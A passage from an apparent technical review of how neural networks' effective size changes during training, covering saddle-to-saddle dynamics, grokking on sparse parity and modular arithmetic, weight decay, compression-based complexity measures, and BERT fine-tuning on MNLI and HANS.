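| 3.0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.2% | 4% |

The weakest mode accounts for about 1/21 of the initial ID error, since $4^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 = 21$. At $t = 1.5$, training looks nearly finished on ID data, but most of the improvement on the OOD test is still to come. These numbers are illustrative and don't model any real network, though fine-tuned BERT models show a similar delay between ID and OOD accuracy.

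The measured effective size also depends on the tolerance here. Deleting the weakest mode from the fully trained network would raise the ID error by slightly under 5% of its initial value, so an experimenter who allowed a 5% change would find that two modes are enough and miss the one that the OOD test depends on.

### When one unit's worth of work uses every neuron

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the picture to neurons, attention heads and convolutional kernels (small filters that a network slides across an image). The paper proves two facts about any layer that adds up the outputs of similar units. First, if a narrow network can come to rest at some solution, a wider network can too, for instance with its extra units set to zero. Second, some relations between weights persist once they hold.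 Two neurons with identical weights receive identical corrections, so they stay identical, and in many networks a neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. As long as such a relation holds, the wide network can compute only what a narrower one could. The paper defines the wide network's effective width as the number of units that the narrower network would need.

These theorems show that a route through solutions of increasing width exists, but not whether training follows it. Zhang and colleagues analyse that question, partly by approximation, for two kinds of two-layer network with small initial weights. In linear networks, every neuron's weights grow fastest along the strongest direction in the data, so all the neurons line up with it. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, a head grows faster as it gets larger, so the head that happens to start with the largest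 weights outgrows the others, which stay near zero until later.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding heads shortens the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the starting sizes are closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network has little effect. If all the modes in the data are equally strong, a linear network goes from using none of them to all of them in one step, but linear self-attention still has plateaus.

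The difference also affects the results of pruning. In linear self-attention, an experimenter could delete the heads with near-zero weights, so the smallest faithful subnetwork would grow one head at a time. In a linear network of 100 neurons that each supply a hundredth of the same rank-one output, the effective width is one, but deleting 99 neurons shrinks the output to a hundredth of its size. Zhang and colleagues adjust the remaining weights when they remove a unit, whereas pruning leaves them unchanged. Pruning might still reduce this network to a single neuron if only the highest-scoring answer had to stay the same, but it would keep nearly all the neurons if the outputs themselves had to match.

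Some networks do not follow the staircase. Neurons that use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, align early in training, but this does not limit the network to the output of a narrower one. Networks with large random initial weights generally skip the stages, so experimenters can use the initial scale to influence whether training follows them. In deep networks, nobody has worked out which layers would add the next unit.

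Deep nonlinear networks can also learn several features at once. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analyse networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, trained to imitate a target made of several nonlinear features. They prove that all the features leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the spread of the inputs fix in advance. During the escape, the network's output grows along a single input direction that combines the features. A count of directions would therefore stay at one while the network was learning several features, and performance on an OOD test of one feature need not improve late.

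*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves a weaker form of the low-rank result for deep networks with ReLU neurons, which turn negative totals into zero. Along the fastest way out of the first saddle, the later layers have approximately rank one, and they get slowly closer to it with depth. The guaranteed gap between a layer's strongest direction and the rest grows with the fourth root of the layer's position, so it doubles between layer 16 and layer 256. The first few layers can have higher rank, and Bantzis and colleagues construct a small dataset for which the first layer has rank two. Like Jacot and colleagues, they leave the later steps as a conjecture.

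### The pull of weight decay

The staircase gives reasons for the used part of the model to grow. Once the model has fitted the training examples, weight decay can shrink that part by favouring the solution that needs smaller weights for the same confidence. The model keeps shifting towards that solution because greater confidence still lowers the loss, even when every training answer is already right.

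Varma and colleagues argue that grokking requires two conditions besides this efficiency advantage. The rule must generalise where memorisation does not, and the network must learn the rule more slowly than it memorises. They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for the rule and one for memorisation, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. When all three conditions held, the test error fell late. When the rule was less efficient than memorisation, the error never fell, and when the two were equally quick to learn, it fell without a delay.

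Because the rule's advantage over memorisation grows with the amount of training data, Varma and colleagues predicted a critical dataset size below which training favours memorisation. They then found two effects that follow from this. Networks that had grokked returned to poor test accuracy after further training on a much smaller dataset. Near the critical size, a network improved late but only reached a test accuracy of 83%. If the rule takes up less of the network than memorisation does, the network's effective size should be able to rise again as well as fall.

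The losing solution need not disappear. In the simulation, running a solution at strength $w$ adds $P^2 w^{2/\kappa}$ to the weight penalty, up to a constant factor, where $P$ is the solution's weight norm at full strength and $\kappa$ plays the role of the number of layers. Suppose $P^2$ is 1 for the rule and 4 for memorisation, and the two strengths must add up to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, the mixture with the lowest penalty is 0.8 of the rule and 0.2 of memorisation. Its penalty is 0.8, compared with 1 for the rule alone. With $\kappa = 3$, the same mixture has a penalty of about 2.2, which is higher than the penalty of 1 for the rule alone.

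The formula also shows how loosely the size of the weights is tied to the number of components. If $n$ identical copies of a solution share the work, each runs at strength $w/n$, and the total penalty is

$$n P^2 \left(\frac{w}{n}\right)^{2/\kappa} = n^{\,1 - 2/\kappa}\, P^2 w^{2/\kappa}$$

The weight decay penalty for eight copies is an eighth of the penalty for one when $\kappa = 1$, the same when $\kappa = 2$ and twice as large when $\kappa = 3$. In this simple model, where each copy has its own weights, weight decay spreads the computation over many components in a one-layer network and concentrates it in a few only when the network has three or more layers.

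The choice of dataset also affects when a fall in effective size would show up. While the lookup table and the rule are both active, either one alone answers every training example correctly. If the rule uses fewer components, effective size on training data could drop as soon as the rule has any strength. On held-out data, the full network's answers would still come from the lookup table until the rule became stronger.

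### Neurons that align

Standard training is noisy because each step uses only a small batch of examples. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) study two-layer ReLU networks trained with weight decay and extra random noise at every step. They prove that the neurons' incoming weights and biases end up along at most $2\mathcal{P} - 1$ directions, however many neurons there are, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. They call this effective width collapse. In one simulation, the weights of 1,000 two-input neurons gathered along a small number of directions.

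The theorem describes a limit in which the network is infinitely wide, the steps are infinitely small, training continues forever and the extra noise then goes to zero. The bound can also be enormous, because $\mathcal{P}$ grows roughly as the number of examples raised to the power of the number of input features. For a thousand examples with ten features each, the bound is far larger than the width of any real network.

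Aligned neurons still contribute to the network's output, as in the linear network of 100 neurons, so effective width can collapse while the smallest faithful subnetwork stays large.

Effective size should fall more clearly when neurons die, that is, when their weights shrink to almost nothing. In the update rule that Liang and colleagues use, a neuron that outputs zero on every training input gets no correction from the error, so only weight decay and the extra noise change its weights, which shrink to the level of the noise. This would happen even if the neuron was useful on inputs outside the training distribution, for example because of earlier training on other data.

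### Finding a rule can take more than storing it

A wide network might also need its extra units only early in training. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) examine this possibility with sparse parity in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*. Each input is a list of $D$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The network must find which $k$ positions matter. Once it has found them, a number of neurons proportional to $k$ is enough, however long the list is.

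Finding the positions is harder because, at the start, any single neuron carries little information about them. Singh and colleagues assume that the training algorithm knows each entry of the gradient only to within an error $\tau$, and that it leaves the first layer unchanged when all the entries it receives are zero. If every informative entry is smaller than $\tau$, the algorithm may see only zeros, whichever positions are the right ones, and learning never begins. A more varied set of neurons makes it likelier that some of them respond strongly enough. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$, the effective width needed at the start is

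$$R \approx D^{k-1}\tau^2$$

where $R$ does not distinguish between neurons that differ only in the signs of their weights. If the algorithm averages over $N$ fresh examples, $\tau^2$ is about $1/N$, which gives $N R \approx D^{k-1}$. For $k = 3$ and $D = 100$, the product is 10,000. A network with an effective width of 100 would then need about 100 examples to detect the rule, and one with an effective width of 10 would need about 1,000. Width, precision and training time can thus stand in for one another.

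Effective width is defined differently here, as the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear space can approximate every neuron's activity to a chosen accuracy, so near-copies count once. Singh and colleagues prove how wide the network must be at the start of training, but not that it becomes narrower afterwards. Their result does explain why a network could start with many more neurons than the rule needs and no longer need most of them at the end. In networks trained on parity, Merrill and colleagues saw a few neurons' weights grow rapidly as the rule came to dominate the network's predictions.

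### Which units the shifted inputs need

All of these results concern how a network fits its training distribution. Whether recruiting or losing a unit helps OOD generalisation depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs. In the three-mode example, performance on an OOD test that needed only the strongest mode would improve while most of the ID error remained. Performance would never improve on a test along an input direction that did not vary in training.

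A shift can also make the same growth harmful. Suppose the weakest mode has strength $+1$ in the training data and $-1$ in the OOD data. The OOD error on this mode is then $(-1 - a)^2$, which rises from about 1 to 4 as $a$ grows from 0.01 to 1. The number of modes in use grows exactly as before, but OOD performance gets worse. Similarly, losing a unit can help if it encoded a coincidence in the training data, or hurt if it encoded something the new inputs require.

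According to Levine, researchers currently observe OOD behaviour after training and cannot predict it. In a standard example, a game-playing agent always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level and learned to move right. This became obvious only when the coin was somewhere else. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and asks how likely a trained network is to move right instead of towards the coin. If the agent's decision rule is linear, the input encoding determines the answer. For networks of finite width, the question is open even with two hidden neurons.

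## Small networks on algorithmic tasks: effective size falls as the rule is learned

The clearest fall in effective size comes from sparse parity, a task in which the answer is the product of a few numbers in a longer list of +1s and −1s. Merrill and colleagues used lists of 40 numbers, of which only three matter. Knowing one or two of those three gives no information about the answer, so a network can't learn the rule one number at a time.

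Their networks had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons. They trained each on 1,000 examples with a weight decay of 0.01 and tested it on 100 others. They used the hinge loss, which penalises an example until the network's score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. They repeated the experiment five times with new training examples and initial weights. The networks soon got every training example right, but their test accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until it jumped to 100% much later.

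Merrill and colleagues tracked effective size with the magnitude ranking described earlier. They kept the neurons with the largest incoming weights and counted how many were needed to match the full network's answer on every input. They call this number "effective sparsity", although it counts the neurons that remain. It fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped. In the end, three of the networks needed six neurons and two needed eight. Results were similar when the researchers cut weight decay to a tenth, and when the answer depended on four numbers instead of three.

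Effective size also falls when it is calculated from the training examples alone. Checkpoints can be compared fairly on these examples because the network answers them correctly both before and after the jump. The hinge loss also pushes their scores away from zero, which makes it less likely that a few borderline cases inflated the earlier counts.

### Why eight neurons are enough

Three numbers that are each +1 or −1 can form eight patterns, and a network can use one neuron for each. For a pattern $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$, let the neuron compute

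$$h_s(x) = \max(0,\; s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + s_3x_3 - 2)$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the relevant numbers. If all three match the pattern, the sum is 3 and the neuron outputs 1. If any of them differs, the sum is at most 1 and the neuron outputs 0. Exactly one neuron is therefore active on any input, and its outgoing weight can be the correct answer for its pattern. The neuron for $(+1, +1, -1)$, for example, has an outgoing weight of −1.

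Six neurons also suffice. Merrill and colleagues give one neuron to each of the four patterns whose answer is +1, with an outgoing weight of +10. Two broader neurons, with outgoing weights of −1, cover the other four patterns. These broader neurons also respond to two of the +1 patterns, but the +10 weights outweigh them there. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the trained networks learned something like these constructions, but their only evidence is that the networks always kept six or eight neurons.

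A network with four neurons can also do the task by using the sum of the three numbers, but none of the five runs produced this solution. A trained network's effective size can therefore be larger than the rule requires.

### Two competing subnetworks

To see how the small subnetwork took over, Merrill and colleagues tracked the average weight norm (the overall size of a neuron's weights) through training in three groups: the neurons of the final subnetwork, all the other neurons, and a random group as large as the final subnetwork. The averages were similar until shortly before test accuracy jumped. The final subnetwork's norms then grew rapidly, while most of the others decayed towards zero. Growing weights can reduce the number of neurons a network effectively uses, because the neurons with the largest weights dominate the sum that determines the answer.

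Merrill and colleagues selected these neurons for their large weights at the end of training, so some growth was inevitable. The timing is more informative, because the growth could have been gradual or happened long before the jump.

Two further observations fit their account of a competition between subnetworks, in which weight decay favours the sparse one once the network has fitted its training data. The neurons that dominated early in training grew slightly and then became inactive, while those that dominated at the end had been almost inactive before. After the jump, the sparse subnetwork alone reproduced the full network's test predictions, and the remaining neurons alone matched them less and less closely, which suggests that the network had replaced its first solution instead of building on it.

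The first solution a network learns may do more than memorise the training examples. In a separate experiment, Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Before the jump, a transformer trained on division got almost no held-out examples right, but one trained on addition did better than guessing. Its accuracy matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped, so it had apparently learned that $a+b$ equals $b+a$ before it learned to add.

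Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, used the same parity task and measure of effective size, with 20 runs per design. In one design, which added five mechanisms to regulate the neurons' activity and connections, an average of seven neurons reproduced the full network's answers. Training accuracy reached 90% in epoch 12 and test accuracy in epoch 14, so a small solution can form without a long period of memorisation first. However, some of the added mechanisms remove connections or limit activity, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

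### A network that generalises with nearly all its neurons

Other researchers have counted inactive neurons. According to *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), the share of inactive neurons falls quickly while a network memorises and rises again as training continues. Stronger weight decay makes this rise start earlier and shortens the delay before generalisation. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses a task based on a simple physical model of a magnet, reports that a substantial fraction of neurons became inactive between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while the network was learning to generalise. The number of active neurons is only a rough measure of effective size, because an active neuron may not affect the answer.

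In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) asked whether effective size has to fall. They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 31 and measured effective size by applying the inverse Simpson index to the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights. When an ordinary network first fitted its training data, the index was 99.7% of the first hidden layer's 256 neurons. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, it had fallen to between 59% and 67%, and it changed little afterwards.

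At each training step, every neuron's incoming weights receive a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the correction that would reduce the error. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much weaker corrections than others, and weight decay overwhelms the weak corrections, so those neurons fall out of use. Sager and colleagues then changed the procedure by rescaling every neuron's gradient to the same strength without changing its direction. The networks still generalised after a delay and used the same method, which represents numbers as angles on a circle, but nearly all their neurons kept large outgoing weights.

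| | Ordinary training | Equal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Inverse Simpson index | 154 | 254 |
| Neurons left after removing the smallest first | about 97 | about 205 |
| Neurons left after greedy pruning | 65 | 96 |

The last two rows give the number of neurons left just before test accuracy fell below 90%. Greedy pruning tests the effect of each removal, so it comes closer to the true effective size than the other counts. It reduces the difference between the two networks from 100 neurons to 31.

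The index can stay near its maximum while a network learns to generalise, so generalisation doesn't require a widespread loss of neurons. Effective size could still have fallen in the network with equal gradients, because 96 of its neurons were enough by the end. Sager and colleagues also switched an ordinary network to equal gradients after it had learned the rule. The index rose from 60% to over 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. The number of neurons that carry a rule can therefore change a lot without the rule changing.

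### Returning the final subnetwork to the start

If the network is slow to generalise because it must first find the right subnetwork, supplying that subnetwork at the start should shorten the delay. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested this with a method from research on lottery tickets, subnetworks that train well on their own. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, removed the 60% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their initial values, and trained the resulting subnetwork.

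The subnetwork's test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. The delay between the two also shrank in a transformer and on sparse parity, polynomial regression and handwritten digits. Subnetworks taken from checkpoints before epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet fully generalised, did not fully generalise either. With 90% of the weights removed, the subnetwork no longer learned the task.

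As one control, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the initial weights of a full network until their total size matched that of the subnetwork. This network generalised much more slowly than the subnetwork. As a second control, they removed the same share of weights before training, either at random or with one of three established methods. The networks pruned with those methods did worse than the full network, and some did worse than those pruned at random. How soon a network generalises therefore depends on which weights remain, and not only on its size.

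Minegishi and colleagues also started from a network that had memorised its training data, froze its weights and trained only a mask. After 2,000 epochs, the masked network got 92% of the test examples right. They conclude that finding a good subnetwork is enough to turn a memorising network into one that generalises. But as explained earlier, a mask over individual weights can supply much of the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the memorising network already contained a working solution. The mask in the lottery-ticket experiment may also carry part of the solution, since it came from a network that had already learned the rule.

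Late generalisation also occurs in models without neurons. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. One of their Gaussian processes learned three-bit parity with 37 irrelevant inputs. The linear model needed a contrived setup, with only two training examples and initial weights that strongly favoured misleading features. In both kinds of model, the late improvement disappeared when they removed the complexity penalty from the training objective. If the complexity of a solution is what matters, a fall in the number of neurons may be just one sign of falling complexity.

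### Compressed length

Another way to measure complexity is to ask how short a description of the network can be. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, look for the most compressible set of weights that performs about as well as the original. If $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}(\theta, D)$ its loss on dataset $D$, the compressed length is

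$$C_\varepsilon(\theta) = \min_{\hat\theta} \left\{ \text{length of } \hat\theta \text{ after compression} \;:\; |\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta, D) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, D)| < \varepsilon \right\}$$

This resembles the definition of effective size but uses file size instead of the number of components. However, $\hat\theta$ can have altered weights as well as missing ones, so it need not be a subnetwork.

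The search first replaces each weight matrix with a lower-rank approximation if that takes less space, then rounds all the numbers to multiples of a step size, and finally compresses the result with an ordinary file-compression program. An optimiser tries different ranks and step sizes and keeps the shortest file that satisfies the tolerance. As with pruning, the resulting file size is an upper bound.

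DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with weight decay, random noise in the weights and a penalty on high-rank matrices, compressed length rose during memorisation of the training examples and fell during generalisation on all four operations. The penalty directly encourages compressible weights, so it may explain part of the fall.

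Networks trained without any of these pressures also became more complex as they memorised, but they tended to stay complex and never generalised, so the fall in complexity isn't simply a result of longer training. This comparison can't show that lower complexity causes generalisation, because adding the pressures changed both.

The main results use a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, which is generous. If a network is almost certain of every correct answer, its compressed version can give each one a probability of only about 37% and still be within tolerance. The rise and fall in effective size also appeared at other tolerances.

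The quality of the search mattered more. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without the low-rank step, the files were about twice as long. This looser estimate did not show the pattern on addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. Compressing the original weights gave an almost flat curve on every operation, because most of the file was random detail left over from the start of training. A weak pruning search could likewise miss a real change in effective size.

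### Linear mapping number

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) measures a network's complexity from the function it computes rather than from its weights. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each, so its complexity is roughly the number of formulas it uses. The linear mapping number extends this idea to networks with smooth activation functions.

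To calculate it, Liu and colleagues take two inputs $i$ and $j$ and move from one to the other in a straight line. If the outputs also change linearly along the way, the two inputs probably share a formula. Their score $L_{ij}$ is the squared correlation between each output and the position along the line, averaged over the outputs, and is 1 if the change is perfectly linear. The scores for all pairs form a matrix. If $\tilde\lambda_i$ are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to one, the linear mapping number is

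$$\mathrm{LMN} = 2^{S}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log_2 \tilde\lambda_i$$

If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with a score of 1 within each group and 0 between groups, there are three equal non-zero eigenvalues and the number is 3.

They trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on XOR for pairs of five-digit binary numbers, where each digit of the answer is 1 if the two corresponding input digits differ. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily from when the network had fitted its training data until it generalised. Over this period it was nearly a linear function of the test loss, whereas the size of the weights had a more complicated relationship with the loss. These results are for the mapping from the first hidden layer to the output. For modular addition, the numbers for the other layers levelled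 off soon after memorisation instead of declining slowly.

On XOR, the number rose briefly after the network had reached perfect test accuracy, then fell again, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating the four possible pairs at each digit (00, 01, 10 and 11) separately, which gives $5 \times 4 = 20$ cases, and treating 01 and 10 as the same, which gives $5 \times 3 = 15$. They did not check this by examining the network's internals. Whatever the cause, the rise shows that complexity can increase without any loss of accuracy on held-out data.

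### Separate counts for training and test inputs

A network may treat familiar and new inputs differently, and a single measure of complexity can hide this. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, calculate one count for each. They approximate the network's prediction for an input $x$ as a weighted sum of the $n$ training labels, plus a term that depends on its initial predictions. If $s(x)$ is the list of weights on the labels, the effective number of parameters for a set of inputs $I$ is

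$$p(I) = \frac{n}{|I|} \sum_{x \in I} \|s(x)\|^2$$

where $\|s(x)\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Like the effective degrees of freedom described earlier, the count is 1 if every prediction is the average label and $n$ if every prediction copies a single label, but researchers can also calculate it for inputs outside the training data.

Jeffares and colleagues find the weights on the labels by adding up the approximate effect of every training step on each prediction. The approximation holds only if the steps are small, and the weighted-sum form requires squared-error loss. They tested two cases of late generalisation, polynomial regression and handwritten digits. In earlier work on these tasks, the overall size of the network's weights grew late in training on the regression task and shrank on the digits, so weight size alone could not account for both. In each case, after the network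 had fitted its training data, the effective parameter counts for training and test inputs moved apart as test error continued to fall.

Jeffares and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network still fits individual training labels closely but makes smoother predictions elsewhere. In a related experiment with networks of increasing width, once the networks were large enough to fit all their training data, the count for test inputs fell while the count for training inputs kept rising, so a measure based only on training inputs would not have shown the fall. The calculation doesn't use labels for the test inputs, so researchers could also apply it to OOD inputs whose correct answers they don't know.

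### A "dimension" that rises or falls

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, reports an "effective dimensionality" that increases when a network learns its task. Despite its name, this quantity describes the gradient, not how much of the network is in use.

The calculation borrows from a model of earthquakes. It links the network's parameters in an artificial graph and starts from the gradient at one step of training. Any parameter whose gradient is above a threshold, set at the 90th percentile, passes 30% of it to its neighbours. This may push some of them over the threshold, so that they pass on part of theirs. The size of this avalanche is the total number of times that parameters do so. Wang repeats the procedure in networks with different numbers of parameters $N$ and fits the largest avalanche to

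$$s_{\max} \propto N^D$$

The exponent $D$ is the dimension. It is about 1 when gradients are random and unrelated, so the largest avalanche grows in proportion to the size of the network. Estimating $D$ requires networks of several sizes, so it is not a property of a single checkpoint.

On XOR with two one-digit inputs, $D$ rose from 0.90 to 1.20 as the networks learned the task. Wang used all four possible inputs for both training and testing, so this rise could not show generalisation. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) applies the method to addition modulo 59, with a fifth of the examples held out. $D$ fell from 1.12 to 0.92 when the transformers generalised, and stayed above 1 in runs that never generalised.

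Wang argues that both tasks cross the same critical value from opposite sides. Either way, the change in $D$ is weak evidence about effective size, because a gradient shows how training would change the weights, not which components the network needs for its answers. The rise in $D$ on XOR therefore doesn't conflict with the fall in effective size that Merrill and colleagues found on parity.

### New examples from the same source

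These studies show delayed ID generalisation. Merrill and colleagues drew their training and test lists from the same source, and the modular arithmetic experiments randomly split a single table of sums into training and test sets. The networks in these studies began by fitting individual examples, whereas the BERT models whose effective size rises began with a heuristic.

A stricter test on modular arithmetic could hold out a whole block of the table, such as every sum of two numbers above 40. Networks that receive each number as a separate symbol could not handle a number missing from training, because they would not have learned what its symbol means.

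On parity, even a very small subnetwork could fail an OOD test. Suppose training has left each neuron in the eight-neuron construction with an incoming weight of 0.06 on each of the 37 irrelevant numbers. The network is still right about 99.6% of the time on random lists, because positive and negative numbers mostly cancel. But if the irrelevant numbers are all +1, they add 2.22 to every neuron's total. The neuron that matches the pattern then outputs 3.22, and the three neurons whose patterns differ from it in one position output 1.22 each. Those three have outgoing weights of the opposite sign, and their combined 3.66 exceeds the matching neuron's 3.22, so the network gives the wrong answer for all eight patterns.

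## Fine-tuned language models: effective size grows as they generalise

Effective size instead grows when language models learn to compare sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues measured it at several points while they fine-tuned BERT. On sentence pairs that a word-matching heuristic gets wrong, effective size rose steeply as the model began to answer correctly. The better answers also depended on attention heads that the model had used while it followed the heuristic.

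### Two tasks with a shortcut

The first task, MNLI, has about 393,000 training pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager." When the second sentence only repeats words from the first, the answer is usually "implies", so shared words are a useful clue.

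HANS tests whether a model relies on this clue. "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists", in the same order, but does not imply it. In half the HANS pairs the first sentence does imply the second, so a model that always answers "implies" scores 50% on the whole test. Bhaskar and colleagues measured OOD accuracy on the other half, where such a model scores zero.

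That half contains fifteen kinds of sentence pair. They focused on the four that their BERT model handled best:

| Kind of pair | First sentence | Second sentence, not implied | BERT's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The doctor advised the president. | The president advised the doctor. | 86.7% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 73.5% |
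| If | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The actor ran. | 33.0% |
| Verb | The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted. | The tourists shouted. | 33.4% |

Guessing between "implies" and "does not imply" would give 50%, so the model still followed the heuristic more than half the time on two of these four.

In the second task, QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?", which do. Questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing, but PAWS contains many pairs that don't, such as "Is a contagious yawn also fake?" and "Is a fake yawn also contagious?" Bhaskar and colleagues used only the 8,696 PAWS pairs in which the two questions differ in meaning.

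### Late progress on rare examples

Accuracy on these tests keeps rising long after accuracy on the original tasks has levelled off. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT for twenty epochs. Its accuracy on held-out MNLI and QQP pairs stopped improving after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. Averaged over five seeds, BERT scored 62.5% on all of HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that fine-tuned it for less time and reached almost the same accuracy on MNLI.

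The late progress comes from a few exceptions in the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs, about one in 540, in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

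The HANS pairs in which the premise does not imply the hypothesis are only partly new to the model, since similar pairs occur in its training data, though rarely. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalise well from a few counterexamples but do not extrapolate to patterns they have never seen. If so, the rise in effective size might come from learning exceptions to a heuristic. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI without the counterexamples would test this. If the explanation is right, accuracy on HANS should stay low and effective size should stay flat.

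The delay resembles grokking, but the parity networks had fitted every training example before they generalised, so a rule could later replace the memorised cases. BERT took more than fifteen epochs to bring its training error on the rare pairs close to zero, and its accuracy on HANS began to rise while it was still learning these pairs, which were the examples that mattered most.

### Flat on MNLI, rising on HANS

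Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five epochs (61,360 steps), saving a checkpoint every 500 steps. They measured effective size separately on held-out MNLI pairs, HANS, and an equal mixture of the two. For each, they used the learned masks described earlier, with sparsities in steps of 5%, three seeds and a tolerance of three points.

Effective size stayed roughly the same on MNLI throughout fine-tuning, but rose steeply on HANS and on the mixture as accuracy on HANS improved. The pattern was the same for QQP and PAWS, but the effect was smaller.

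At the end of fine-tuning, subnetworks with half of the components (78 of 156) came within about three points of the full model on MNLI. On HANS, Bhaskar and colleagues found no subnetwork with fewer than 70% of the components (about 109) that generalised as well as the full model. The searches never removed an MLP layer, so these two sizes correspond to about 66 and 97 attention heads.

Accuracy on HANS fell fairly smoothly as sparsity increased, so the OOD effective size depends heavily on the tolerance. A larger tolerance would give a smaller size.

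The MNLI run may also have ended too soon to show the whole curve. It lasted five epochs, whereas Tu and colleagues saw accuracy on HANS improve until about the tenth. Bhaskar and colleagues trained for longer on QQP, where their accuracy curves cover about ten epochs. Effective size fell late in the parity networks, and a longer MNLI run might show whether BERT's would fall too. Bhaskar and colleagues do not list weight decay among their training settings, and it is the main pressure towards a smaller network in the theories described earlier.

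### Agreement on MNLI, disagreement on HANS

The searches also produced subnetworks that were equally good on MNLI but had different strengths on HANS. Twelve subnetworks at 50% sparsity ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% in accuracy on the "if" pairs. The one that scored 50.2% got only 19.5% of the swapped pairs right, while another got 41.4% of the swapped pairs but only 18.0% of the "if" pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues describe such subnetworks as generalising partially, to different kinds of pair. However, 41.4% is less than half of the full model's accuracy on swapped pairs.

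At 70% sparsity, twelve more subnetworks still scored between 74% and 76% on MNLI but got almost nothing right on most of the HANS pairs. Removing components therefore tends to leave a network that follows the heuristic.

Bhaskar and colleagues counted how often each of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in these subnetworks. At 50% sparsity, 18 heads appeared in all twelve subnetworks and 32 appeared in none. Nine of the 18 also appeared in all twelve subnetworks at 70% sparsity. If each subnetwork at 70% sparsity had kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads common to all twelve would be less than 0.0001. These nine heads also appeared in the MNLI subnetworks from the checkpoint just before accuracy on HANS began to rise.

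Random selection is a weak comparison, though. Every search looked for heads that reproduce the same model's answers, so the searches should all find the heads that matter most for those answers, whether or not a new solution has replaced the old one. Finding the same heads before and after generalisation is stronger evidence, because two competing subnetworks should share few components. But the searches at both checkpoints might only have found the heads that BERT uses for ordinary MNLI pairs. Testing whether the heads also matter for HANS requires removing them.

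### The heuristic core

Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core, because most of them seem to do something simple. Four attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, for example from "doctor" to "doctor". Other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token. Those in the higher layers are harder to describe, but they often attend to the special token that separates the two sentences, where they may collect information about the whole pair.

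If these heads served only the heuristic, the full model should do better on HANS without them. For most of them, the opposite happened. The table gives the accuracy of the final BERT model, in percent, after the removal of selected core heads:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Swap | Preposition | If | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
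| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
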